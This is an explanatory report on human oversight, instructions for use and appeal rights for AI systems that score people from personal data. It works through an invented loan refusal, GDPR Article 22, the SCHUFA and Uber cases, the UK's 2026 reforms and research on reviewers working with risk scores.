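# Human oversight, instructions for use and appeals for AI systems that process personal data

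## What do human oversight, instructions for use and appeal mean for AI that processes personal data?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors what the system produces and has the power to change or stop it. Instructions for use are the document in which the system's supplier tells customers what the system is for, how well it works, where it fails and how to read its results. An appeal is a request from someone affected by a decision for the organisation to review it and correct it if it is wrong. The three come up together when organisations such as lenders, employers, insurers and welfare offices use AI to score, rank or make decisions about people from their personal data.

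### A loan refusal

The following invented case serves as the example throughout. Someone applies for a personal loan at a bank in the European Union. The bank runs the application through an AI system bought from a software company. The inputs include two missed payments on the applicant's credit record and five years in their present job. The system estimates an 18% chance that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The bank refuses everyone above 12%, so it refuses this applicant.

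The 18% describes a group. If the estimate is sound, about 18 of every hundred applicants with records like this one will default and 82 will repay, but the bank cannot tell from the figure which this applicant would do. The bank chose the 12% limit itself. Suppose that a default costs the bank a little over seven times what it earns on a loan that is repaid. At a 12% default rate, the earnings on 88 good loans just cover the losses on 12 bad ones. At 18%, the bank loses money on the group as a whole, so refusing all hundred is a reasonable lending policy, even though about 82 of them would have repaid.

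Four parties have a part in the refusal, and each knows something that the others do not.

| Role | In the loan case | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The applicant | Why the two payments went missing, and what has changed since | Which data the system used, how much each counted, where the bank drew its line |
| Reviewer | A loan officer | The file, the 18%, the bank's 12% rule | Whatever the applicant has not told the bank; often, how the system arrived at 18% |
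| Deployer | The bank | Its lending policy and how its past loans turned out | How the supplier built and tested the system, beyond what the supplier discloses |
| Provider | The software company | The training data, the test results, the known weaknesses | This applicant, and what the bank's staff do with the number |

The missed payments might be due to a hospital stay, late wages, or another bank's mistake with a direct debit. The credit record shows two missed payments in every case.

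### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from two EU laws, which use different names for the same bank. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in its opening chapter, *General provisions*, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, a term that excludes companies. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, explains that the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. On that reading, the 18% is the applicant's personal data, just as the missed payments are.

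The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. Here it is the bank, which decided to score applicants and what to do with the scores. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The software company is a processor if it runs the scoring on its own servers on the bank's instructions, but not if it only delivers software that the bank runs itself, because it then handles none of this applicant's data. The bank remains the controller even if it leaves technical details to a supplier. *AI Meets the GDPR* gives the example of a company that stores backups of customer data with a cloud service and lets the service choose the hardware and security settings. The company is still the controller because it decides which data to process, how long to keep them and who may receive them.

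The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) calls the software company the provider and the bank the deployer. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, list predictions, content, recommendations and decisions among the outputs of an AI system. The 18% is a prediction. According to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an early legal analysis of automated decisions, a decision has to bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. The 18% estimate does not bind the bank, and it becomes a decision only when the bank applies the 12% rule and issues a refusal.

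Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, separates the two steps in the same way. Its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), describes an insurer that turns drivers' social media posts into a risk score. Producing the score is profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal aspects of someone. Setting the premium from the score is automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement, that is, if nobody really assesses the case. Exactly what counts as meaningful involvement is a legal question that has been disputed.

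### Where a person can come in

A person can review the loan case before the refusal takes effect. The officer reads the file and considers whether the bank should follow the 18% before the applicant hears anything. A person can also supervise the system as a whole without reviewing this application. For example, a risk manager tracks how many people the system refuses and how many accepted borrowers default, and can have the system corrected or switched off. Finally, a person can review the refusal after it has taken effect, if the applicant asks the bank to reconsider.

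The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which preceded the AI Act, gave examples of human oversight. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) matched these examples to the usual labels. An application for social security benefits that only a human may reject has a human "in the loop". A driverless car with a stop button has a human "on the loop". A credit card application that an AI system may reject, as long as a human can review the rejection afterwards, has a human "out of the loop". The White Paper also lists limits built in at the design stage, such as making a car stop operating in poor visibility.

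The errors a person can find depend on where in the process they review decisions. An officer who reads files before the bank acts can question approvals as well as refusals. A supervisor sees patterns, but not all of them, because the bank learns which borrowers default but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Review after a complaint covers only the cases of people who complain. Lazcoz and de Hert cite an argument by the computer scientist Reuben Binns that such review rarely catches loans the bank should not have granted, since nobody appeals against them. Binns also thinks that complaining takes resources that some people have more of than others.

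In ordinary use, "human in the loop" covers all of these arrangements and some others, partly because the phrase has two origins. Lazcoz and de Hert distinguish an engineering sense, in which people help to train and test an algorithm and feed corrections back into it, from a broader sense in which a person keeps the final say. A bank whose staff label old loans as good or bad for training has a human in the loop in the engineering sense, even if no employee sees a refusal before it goes out. The meaning of "out of the loop" also varies. Some writers reserve it for processes with no human at all, while Lazcoz and de Hert use it for review on request. "In the loop" also doesn't specify how much power the person has, so it describes both a loan officer who may change the result and one who may only press "confirm".

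The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, uses a more demanding definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The paper focuses on the period before an output takes effect, when a reviewer can still prevent harm. It also shows that formal authority to intervene may not be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Client advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS concludes that the advisers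 could not meaningfully intervene.

### What each safeguard contributes

The argument for having all three safeguards starts from the fact that a system can weigh only the information it receives, while someone who knows the circumstances can notice what is missing. Bygrave imagined a bank whose automated service tells a customer how much they can borrow. The program ignores some details of the customer's life that would have led the bank to offer a larger loan on better terms. The customer may still be content, because nothing in the offer reveals the fault. The ICO makes the general point that what is true of a large part of the population may not be true of an individual.

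Knowing about the hospital stay helps the loan officer only if the officer also knows what the 18% means. It could be the chance of default within a year or over the whole life of the loan, and "default" could mean one late instalment or a debt that the bank has written off. The officer also needs to know whether the provider has tested the system on people like this applicant. An officer who guesses wrong will weigh a true fact about the applicant against a misunderstood number. The provider has the answers and should include them in the instructions for use, which the AI Act defines as the information given to the deployer about, in particular, a system's intended purpose and proper use.

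An appeal draws on both human oversight and instructions for use. An applicant who is told only that the bank refused can do little except ask it to reconsider. If the bank also discloses that two missed payments weighed heavily, the applicant can produce a hospital letter explaining them, or show that one of the payments was never late. Bygrave reasoned that if people have a right to know the logic of an automated decision, the decision-maker has to understand that logic and keep documentation that sets out at least the categories of data and the role each plays. Lazcoz and de Hert similarly read the GDPR's right to human intervention as a means of making the right to contest a decision usable.

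There are good reasons to doubt that human oversight works so smoothly. The oldest comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes at length. Organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A bank, for example, would be unlikely to buy software to predict defaults if its loan officer could predict them better. The officer's check therefore makes sense only if the officer knows something the software does not. That is far from certain before the refusal goes out, because the officer is mostly looking at the same file. The applicant's own account usually arrives later, with the complaint. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the European data protection authorities' guidelines reflect this difference. Under the guidelines, a review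 on request should consider any further information from the person concerned, but there is no such recommendation for a review before the decision is issued.

Lazcoz and de Hert worry instead that few individuals can effectively contest this sort of processing through appeals. They would rather treat human involvement as part of the controller's duty to answer for its decisions, whether or not anyone complains. On that view, the bank should be able to show that its officers' reviews make decisions more accurate and fair. It would need evidence for this, since the EDPS says that putting a human into the process is unlikely, on its own, to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

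### From the French law of 1978 to the present rules

Legal limits on automated decisions are older than most of the technology. France's *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* barred governmental and private decisions appraising human conduct from resting solely on automatic processing of data that described a person's profile or personality. It also gave people a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them. Bygrave found that very few countries had copied the French rule before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 of the directive required member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects, such as creditworthiness. The Commission gave two reasons for the right while drafting the directive. In 1990 it feared that institutions would base decisions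 on a person's "data shadow" and leave the person no influence over the outcome. In 1992 it added that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The right had little effect in practice, and Lazcoz and de Hert describe it as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to circumvent. Article 22 of the GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applicable since 2018, kept the core of the rule and spelled out rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

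The GDPR regulates what organisations may do with personal data, with or without AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates the supply and use of AI systems, including those that process no personal data. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that score creditworthiness.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act and, among other changes, set a new timetable for the high-risk rules. Changes to the GDPR are so far only proposals. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced the member states' negotiating position. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position would keep the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations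 with the European Parliament come next.

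## When does data protection law require a person to take part in a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. An organisation needs a legal ground to make such a decision, and must then usually let the affected person ask for a human to review it. If the organisation has no legal ground, a person must assess the case before the decision takes effect. Britain loosened its version of the rule in February 2026, so most British organisations can now make these decisions automatically and offer human review afterwards.

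### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when an organisation makes a decision about someone without meaningful human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A bank whose decision falls outside Article 22 must still follow the rest of the GDPR, including the duty to keep personal data accurate.

Neither the GDPR nor the UK GDPR, the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, defines "decision". In its draft guidance of 31 March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO interprets the word broadly, to cover any conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. The ICO excludes software that merely applies a rule someone has already set, such as a payment system that accepts some kinds of card and rejects others. It includes a lettings platform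 that analyses a person's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then allows or blocks a lease. The bank's loan refusal is in the same category as the lettings platform's decisions, because the 18% that the software compares with the bank's 12% limit is an evaluation of the applicant. This is so even though a manager fixed the limit in advance and the software only compares the two numbers.

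A legal effect changes someone's legal status or rights, as a visa refusal, a tax bill or a fine does. A similarly significant effect changes someone's circumstances, opportunities or choices to a comparable degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan applicant's case meets this test. Other cases depend more on context. The ICO doubts that film recommendations qualify, but thinks that a game which profiles children to keep them playing probably does. It also warns that the same system can have a trivial effect on most people and a serious one on a few. The ICO advises an organisation that cannot confidently tell the two groups apart to apply the safeguards to everyone.

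Most disputes are about the word "solely". In the loan case, whether it applies depends on what the officer does between seeing the 18% and sending the refusal.

Article 22 is a general prohibition on such decisions. This was also disputed, because the article gives people a "right not to be subject to" them, which could mean that a decision is lawful until somebody objects. The European data protection authorities treated the article as a prohibition in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 (WP251), and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed. A bank with no legal ground for automating its refusals therefore breaks the law with each one, whether or not the applicant complains, and a regulator can act on its own initiative.

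### The three exceptions

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated significant decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

The bank would probably try the contract exception first, since the applicant wants a loan agreement. This exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract, and WP251 reads that word narrowly. Automation is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive route. WP251 accepts that volume can make automation necessary, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and needs software to remove the irrelevant ones. A bank with a few hundred loan applications a day and a staff of loan officers has a weaker case, because the officers could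 decide.

Whether the law authorises an automated decision depends on the country. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as possible purposes, and the authorising law must contain its own safeguards. Explicit consent must be freely given under the GDPR, so it can be harder to obtain than it seems. If a bank lends only to applicants who agree to an automated decision, it will struggle to show that they had a real choice. Its case would be stronger if applicants could choose to have a loan officer decide instead, without reducing their chances of getting the loan.

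A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision may use special categories of data, such as health information, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. If the applicant explained the missed payments with a hospital letter, and the bank fed the letter into the scoring system, the bank could no longer rely on the contract exception alone.

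### SCHUFA and the score as the decision

Lenders often buy scores from another organisation, so it can be unclear who takes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, estimates how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies the estimates to lenders. After a lender refused a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data lay behind the score and asked it to delete entries the applicant considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender took the decision.

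The Court of Justice ruled against that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. To assess the effect on the applicant, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases.

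The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the agency would fall outside Article 22 and would not owe the applicant the related information. The lender would owe that information but generally not have it, because only the agency knew how it had calculated the score.

This affects whether the 18% counts as a decision in law. On Bygrave's older account, an estimate becomes a decision only when someone bound by it acts. After SCHUFA, an estimate that reliably determines what happens next can count as a decision before anyone acts. The court left the German judges to check whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

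In the loan case, the result depends on how the bank has arranged its process:

- If the software compares 18% with 12% and sends the letter, the bank has taken a solely automated decision.
- If an officer confirms every refusal without looking into it, the legal position is the same.
- If the officer really assesses the file and can approve the loan, the bank's own decision is not solely automated.
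- If the bank had bought the 18% from an outside credit agency and its officers followed such scores in almost every case, the agency would be taking an automated decision too, and would need an exception of its own.

The court did not say how much influence a score must have to count as "strongly". If careful officers read every file and still agree with the score 97 times out of 100, their review may be genuine, even though the score predicts nearly every outcome. The test in WP251 is the quality of the review, while the test in the SCHUFA judgment is the influence of the score, so the two can lead to different conclusions. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one bank both produces and uses the score, since the case concerned a score passed to another organisation. The concern about missing information is weaker when a single bank is responsible for both steps.

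Authorities have since acted against automated credit checks in other settings. According to PPC Land, a trade news site covering advertising and data law, Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

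### What makes involvement meaningful

WP251 set the basic test for human involvement under Article 22. An organisation cannot avoid the article by inventing human involvement, and a member of staff who routinely applies the system's results without influencing them does not count as involved. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, the organisation should also record, in its assessment of the risks of the processing, how far humans are involved and at what stage.

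The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), returned to the question in March 2025 with a consultation on meaningful human intervention. PPC Land reports that the AP's draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm, and to use that authority when the case calls for it. The second requirement matters for a bank whose manual allows overrides but whose reviewers never make them, even when the file plainly supports one.

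The ICO's draft of March 2026 has the most detailed test of the three. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

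The list is open-ended, and the reviewer should meet its criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If officers examine 50 of the bank's 1,000 refusals, the other 950 refusals had no human involvement. The ICO also wants a record of what the reviewer did.

The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a retail bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer objects, so the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement, because the person doing so does not decide anything about the individual case. Heavy profiling calls for extra care because reviewers may find a complex profile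 hard to explain or challenge.

By contrast, the ICO accepts an employer's warning for lateness where an automatic clocking-in system flags the employee, but a human resources manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue the warning. A record of arrival times needs little interpretation, so the manager can understand it without help. An officer would need training to understand an 18% default estimate.

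Neither WP251 nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum time for each case. An officer who has to confirm 120 refusals in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, including opening the file. That might be enough time to check for an obvious data error, but probably not to weigh an unusual payment history. A regulator could reasonably treat the workload as evidence about the quality of the review.

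The ICO's text was still a draft in June 2026, and the final version may differ. The draft shows how the regulator intends to read the law, but a court can disagree with that reading.

Recruitment is likely to be the next test of these criteria. The ICO has studied more than 30 employers, and the EU's data protection authorities plan enforcement on recruitment for 2027. A common way of sifting applications shows why the case-by-case rule matters. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, software rejects 1,800 and a recruiter carefully reads the remaining 200. The employer can truthfully say that a person makes every hiring decision, but 1,800 people have been rejected without anyone looking at their applications.

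### The Uber and Ola cases

The most developed case law concerns ride-hailing drivers. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam heard claims from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. The court accepted that Uber's staff had been involved in the permanent deactivations, and found that a temporary, automatic block had no sufficiently significant effect on the driver.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a stricter view of the permanent deactivations. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the fraud signals. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and noted that the company had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. This reasoning put the burden of proof on Uber, the only party that can know how its staff worked. In related rulings on the same day about Uber and its competitor Ola, the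 court also classified processes such as assigning rides and calculating fraud probability scores as automated decisions, eight months before the Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores.

In a much larger case, the Dutch AP fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and both temporarily and permanently because of low customer ratings. The AP found no human intervention in these decisions. It considered the effect on drivers significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides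 or earn money from the platform.

The AP therefore treated even temporary deactivation as significant, unlike the district court in 2021. This makes sense for someone who lives on weekly earnings. PPC Land reports that the AP also found Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters, 21 August), Uber said that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The AP says that computers did sometimes permanently deactivate drivers with low ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it "no longer"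 permanently deactivates accounts by automated systems alone, which seems to conflict with its claim that it never did.

The company also argued that the fine was disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, other reasons for deactivation, and temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%.

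Sterling reported that Uber would appeal, and PPC Land reported that Uber had filed the appeal. The fine is therefore not final. Uber is also still contesting the AP's two previous fines.

Uber emphasised that drivers could dispute a suspension, which answers only part of the AP's objection. Under the GDPR, review afterwards is a safeguard for automated decisions that one of the exceptions permits. It does not make other automated decisions lawful. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

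The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 explicitly requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### The British rule since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The central test is now in Article 22A, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

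Article 22B reverses the starting point by allowing organisations to take significant decisions by solely automated means unless a specific restriction applies. One restriction covers decisions that use special category data, even in part. These need either explicit consent, or both a reason of substantial public interest and a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. The other restriction prevents organisations from basing solely automated significant decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes approved in advance as being in the public interest, because an organisation that relies on this list does not have to weigh its purpose against the person's interests.

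If the bank in the loan case were British, it could let the software refuse the applicant without showing that automation was necessary. It would still have to provide safeguards, including human intervention on request. If the system also used health information, for instance to interpret a gap in earnings, the special category restriction would apply.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, stating that particular arrangements do or do not amount to meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to strengthen the test, by declaring that bulk confirmation never counts, or to weaken it, by approving an arrangement in which the reviewer has little real influence.

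The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer with a "reject" button has that opportunity even if they never use it, but the bank has to show more than that under Article 22A.

### Where the EU amendment stands

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would overturn the narrow reading of necessity in WP251.

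The member states first dropped the change in an early Council text, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its March analysis, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A milder version returned in April. An explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the right, the prohibition and the three exceptions, and moves the point about contracts to recital 38, in the preamble. In the Council of the EU (2026) text from May, that recital states that a controller may automate the decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated solutions would work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive.

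The move to the preamble matters because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A bank could cite recital 38 to support the contract exception, but a court would still have to decide what "necessary" means in Article 22.

White's account of the negotiating position the member states agreed in October does not mention Article 22. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects its position in February 2027. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form as of December 2026.

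| Question in the loan case | GDPR in December 2026 | Council drafts of April and May 2026 | UK GDPR since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the bank automate the refusal? | Only under the contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent exception | Same three exceptions | Yes, unless a specific restriction applies |
| Does it matter that an officer could have decided? | Yes, it weakens the claim that automation is necessary | No, according to the recital | No, for ordinary data |
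| May the system use health data? | Only with explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Same | Only with explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a necessary contract or legal authority |
| Can the applicant ask for a human after an automated refusal? | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Same | Yes |

### The case for and against loosening the rule

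Supporters of the Commission's proposal want legal certainty. Under the narrow reading of "necessary", a bank that employs loan officers has trouble relying on the contract exception, while an online lender without them can more easily argue that it needs automation. It seems odd that the lender with fewer staff should have more freedom to automate. Applicants may also prefer an answer within seconds, and a loan officer who sees only the same file as the system may add delay and inconsistency without improving the result.

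Another argument for letting banks rely on the contract exception is that if a bank cannot automate openly, it has a reason to place someone between the software and the applicant so that it can describe the process as human. Under the exception, the bank could admit that the decision was automated and give the applicant the exception's safeguards.

Opponents see the prohibition as protection for people who never complain. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making. PPC Land reports an AP survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention. A real human check before the decision does not depend on the applicant knowing about this right.

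PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have been different under the Commission's text. This is plausible as far as the contract exception is concerned, because Uber could have argued that automated deactivation was necessary to its contracts with drivers even though staff were available. Uber would still have owed drivers safeguards, and the finding about inadequate information did not depend on the exception.

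It is uncertain how much the Council's milder version would change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a blog post that favours reform, repeats an earlier warning about the package in general that the authorities that have read the GDPR broadly would read new exemptions narrowly. A clarification in a recital leaves them plenty of room to do so. The argument for loosening also depends on review on request working well enough to replace a check in advance. If few people request a review, or if reviewers rarely change decisions, the applicant loses more than the legal text suggests.

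### When a nominal reviewer removes the safeguards

Article 22 can leave people with fewer rights when an organisation adds a token human step to a decision than when it automates the decision fully. For example, two banks might use the same software to refuse the same applicant. The first sends the refusal automatically, relies on the contract exception and gives the applicant the right to a human review. The second has an officer press "confirm" before the letter goes out, which adds nothing to the decision. It then tells the applicant that a person took the decision, so Article 22 does not apply and there is no right to a further review.

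If the officer does nothing but confirm, the second bank is wrong in law. WP251 supports this reading. When Uber claimed that people had reviewed its decisions, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked for evidence, and the ICO demands a record of each reviewer's involvement for the same reason. Under the SCHUFA judgment, when an outside agency supplies the score, a token reviewer at the bank does not stop the agency's scoring from being an automated decision.

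An applicant cannot tell from a refusal letter whether the officer who signed it spent twenty minutes on the file or two seconds. The bank holds the evidence in its time logs, training and workload records, and notes of individual reviews. A regulator can demand these, but an applicant may not know that there is anything to look for.

If the bank's officers changed none of 10,000 refusals, that would be a strong reason to investigate, but it would not prove that they had failed to review the cases properly. The system's recommendations may have been good, or the files may have contained nothing that could justify a different result. A sample of cases with clear errors or unusual circumstances would provide better evidence, because a working review should catch at least some of them.

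A harder problem, which no test of meaningful involvement can solve, is that the file may be incomplete. Suppose the officer has full authority and reads the file carefully, but wrongly refuses the application because the file does not mention the hospital stay. The human involvement was genuine, so Article 22 no longer applies and the applicant cannot use it to demand a review. Yet the information that would correct the mistake arrives only after the refusal.

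For loans, EU lawmakers have dealt with this by dropping the word "solely". The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. If the loan falls within the directive, the applicant can ask the bank to review the refusal without first proving that the officer did nothing. The national rules implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

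## What does a person who knows the context add to the system's output?

A reviewer can improve on an AI system's output if they have relevant information that the system lacks and depart from the output only when that information justifies it. Some loan officers, social workers and judges do this, but others override the system too often or for poor reasons and make decisions worse. On average across experiments, people working with an AI system perform better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the system alone, whichever is better.

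### What context covers

Context is anything that bears on the decision but did not affect the output. Often it is a fact missing from the inputs, such as a hospital stay that caused a loan applicant to miss payments. The EDPS thinks that when a welfare claim involves undocumented hardship, an automated eligibility system should pass the case to a person.

A reviewer may also know how and why an organisation collected the data. Some child-welfare agencies in the United States score families partly from records of past contact with public services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) raised the concern that relying on such scores could disadvantage people who had sought government support. A social worker who knows where the records come from can allow for this possible bias when considering a family's score.

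A person who knows the context may recognise that conditions have changed since the provider trained the system. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared American car loans on either side of the credit scores at which lenders switched from mostly human to mostly automated approval. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two groups performed about equally well. After it began, defaults rose on the loans with mostly automated approval relative to the others. Lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments, so credit scores overstated how well people were coping. Khoei found that human underwriters gave the inflated scores less weight and anticipated layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit.

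The context also includes the purpose of the decision and its consequences for this person, because a score may measure something other than what the reviewer must decide. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a child-protection agency whose software estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years, while social workers had to decide whether to investigate the family now. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had already been the subject of an investigation in the past year, so another might have achieved little. In the loan case, the applicant may need the money to repair the car they drive to work, and could lose the job if the loan is refused.

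The right response depends on what the officer has learned. If one of the payments was never late, the bank should correct the record and run the system again, because the system can already score someone with one missed payment. If the economy has changed, the problem affects every applicant, and the officer should tell whoever supervises the system. The car repair doesn't change the 18%, but the bank might offer a smaller loan because of it. The hospital stay is harder to deal with, because the officer has to revise the estimate without the system.

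### The hospital stay as a calculation

Suppose the officer learns that both missed payments fell during the hospital stay. To use this fact, the officer needs to know how common such an explanation is among applicants with similar records who go on to default, compared with those who repay. The officer judges it 0.4 times as likely among the defaulters. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, applies it to the odds of default:

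- A risk of 18% corresponds to odds of 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22.
- Multiplying the odds by 0.4 gives about 0.09.
- Converting back, 0.09 ÷ 1.09 is a risk of about 8%.

The revised risk is below the bank's 12% limit, so the officer should approve the loan.

The same result is easier to see in a group of 1,000 applicants whose estimated risk is 18%. About 180 will default and 820 will repay. If a hospital stay explains the missed payments of 82 of the repayers (10%) and 7 of the defaulters (4%), the default risk among these 89 applicants is about 8%. The risk for the other 911 rises slightly, to 19%. The system's estimate was sound for the whole group, and knowing about the hospital stays let the officer identify a safer group within it.

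However, the officer guessed the 0.4 without counting any cases, and it could be too low. A serious illness can reduce someone's earnings for years. People who will default may offer a medical explanation as often as people who won't, since lenders find it persuasive. The system may also have already used a related fact, such as unusually low spending during the same weeks, in which case the officer is partly counting the same evidence twice.

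| Likelihood of the explanation among defaulters, relative to repayers | Revised risk | Result under the 12% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | Approve |
| 0.62 | 12% | Borderline |
| 0.8 | 15% | Refuse |
| 1 (the stay reveals nothing about risk) | 18% | Refuse |
| 1.5 (the stay is a bad sign) | 25% | Refuse |

The officer's estimate of the ratio can be rough, because any ratio below about 0.62 leads to the same approval. But if the true ratio is 1, the risk is 18%, not the 8% the officer believed, and the bank should have refused the loan. With the costs assumed earlier, a hundred loans at a true risk of 8% earn the bank about as much as 33 repaid loans. A hundred at 18% lose about as much as 50 repaid loans earn, and leave 18 borrowers, rather than 8, with a debt they cannot repay. If officers record their reasons, the bank can later check how many of the loans approved because of a hospital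 stay were not repaid.

### People correcting wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether reviewers notice errors. From August 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, calculated from government records. Staff decided whether to send an investigator, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the riskiest cases, which the software labelled "mandatory". The county later discovered that some inputs had been wrong, often because a database query had wrongly returned zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017.

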